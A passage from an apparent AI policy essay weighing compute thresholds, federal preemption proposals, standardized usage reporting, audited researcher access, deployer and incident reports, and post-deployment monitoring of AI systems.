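Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. The same paper notes that regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures.

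Thresholds based on tested capabilities are more closely related to the danger, but they still don't measure harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers' capability thresholds and governments' computing thresholds set duties for developers but do little to specify who may obtain the capability. A model that could help with a cyberattack poses different risks if its developer sells it to a few vetted security firms than if anyone can download it.

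These objections are strong against using computing power to protect job applicants but weaker against using it to prevent catastrophes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept technical triggers if rules about use are impractical for the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare catastrophic AI risks to nuclear safety, where regulators can't wait for damage before acting. Andreessen Horowitz's *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* starts with punishing harmful uses but also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and for a national standard on model transparency.

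The two camps therefore disagree less about principle than about which dangers are plausible and severe enough to justify acting before anyone is hurt. Evidence about use can't settle that disagreement, because finding no catastrophic use in past logs is weak evidence about how the next model will be used.

A draft House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thinks the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the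 government stop releases it considers unsafe.

A law that separates development from use would be hard to apply to requirements to report use. If a state required developers to publish what people do with their models, the requirement would be about use, but the duty would fall on developers. Courts might have to decide whether it regulates development or use.

### Common categories

The easiest improvement would be for developers to report use in the same way. Programming's share of use depends heavily on whether a company counts messages, conversations or tokens, and on whose categories it uses. A common format could specify the unit, the products covered and a short list of categories, including the AI Act's high-risk uses. For each high-risk use, a developer could state how many conversations it had searched and whether the number it found fell below its privacy minimum, so that readers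 would know it had looked.

Developers would keep the conversations and share only totals, so the loss of privacy would be small. They might object that the totals reveal their commercial strengths, but they could give the most sensitive figures to a statistics agency in confidence. They would also have to classify some traffic twice, because a short common list would be too crude for their own research.

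Companies that host models could also publish regular usage figures, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests. These figures would cover some use of open models.

### Audited access for researchers

Even if companies used common categories, readers could not tell whether a company had applied them correctly. An outside auditor could check by reading a random sample of conversations inside the company's secure system and comparing them with the labels. If the company's classifier were right 90% of the time, a sample of 400 conversations would measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points, and one person could check that many in a few weeks.

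The drawback is that a stranger would read 400 people's private messages. The developer could limit the sample to users who have agreed to this, but they may write about different things than other users do. The developer would keep the data throughout, and the auditor would take away only a score. The arrangement would also need a rule that the developer can't choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

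Researchers have also asked for a different kind of access. Many companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who test models in good faith. This would help outsiders find out what a model can be made to do, but it would not give them access to usage logs.

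### Reports from deployers

Developers could learn much more if their customers told them how they use the models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and on 87 papers. It describes information sharing between the companies involved as immature. One workshop participant asked what companies should report up and down the chain, and under what circumstances.

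Some of the obstacles are legal. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers not to share anything. A short form that names the sector, the task and the people affected would avoid most of these problems. Small deployers would still have to fill it in, and they wouldn't know about staff who use personal chatbot accounts at work.

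Each link in the chain also loses some information. If 70% of software firms replied to the developer, and 70% of each firm's customers replied to the firm, the developer would hear about only 49% of those customers. The missing half would probably include the most careless customers.

A regulator may be better placed than the developer to hold these reports. Customers would not have to reveal their business to a supplier that might compete with them, and the regulator could compare deployers that use different models. But the regulator would then hold a valuable collection of trade secrets and would need the staff to read the reports.

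### Incident reports

Incident reporting begins after harm occurs, so nobody has to predict the use. If a law requires companies to report any event in which an AI system contributed to a death, an injury or a large financial loss, the regulator can learn about uses it did not anticipate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition of harm at first so that serious reports are not lost among trivial ones.

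A government agency would hold the reports and pass them to regulators with the right expertise, such as those for medicine or banking. This could be expensive. Administering mandatory cyber incident reporting in the US is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says the benefits probably exceed the cost. Confidentiality may encourage reporting, and NASA already collects confidential aviation safety reports for the aviation regulator. But the timestamps and details in a confidential AI report may still identify the user.

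Under-reporting is the main weakness. People often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it, and a rejected job applicant may have nothing to report. Rao and colleagues found that AI incidents have no agreed definition, that each public database applies its own criteria, and that the databases depend heavily on news coverage. Online forums can give an earlier signal. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply in a Reddit forum on ChatGPT nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

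Regulators also need usage studies to interpret incident reports. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of harm from medical uses and 50 from legal ones. If people ask medical questions ten times as often as legal ones, each legal use is ten times as likely to lead to a reported harm. Without the usage figures, the two would look equally dangerous.

### Monitoring after release

Deployers can also look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Rao and colleagues divide this monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Much of this depends on the use case, so a measure that suits the clinic would be useless to a law firm. One workshop participant said such differences had prevented their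 organisation from building shared monitoring tools.

There is little evidence yet on which monitoring methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other sources outside academic publishing. A law requiring deployers to monitor their systems today would therefore make many of them buy tools that nobody has shown to work.

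Monitoring can also become surveillance of patients and staff, and it takes time that a small clinic may not have. Simple checks would limit both problems. A doctor could review 20 of the model's proposed appointments each month and count how many came too late for the patient's condition. If 400 clinics each sent the software firm the number reviewed and the number that came too late, the firm would have data on 8,000 appointments a month. It could then find a fault too rare for any one clinic to notice, without receiving any patient messages.
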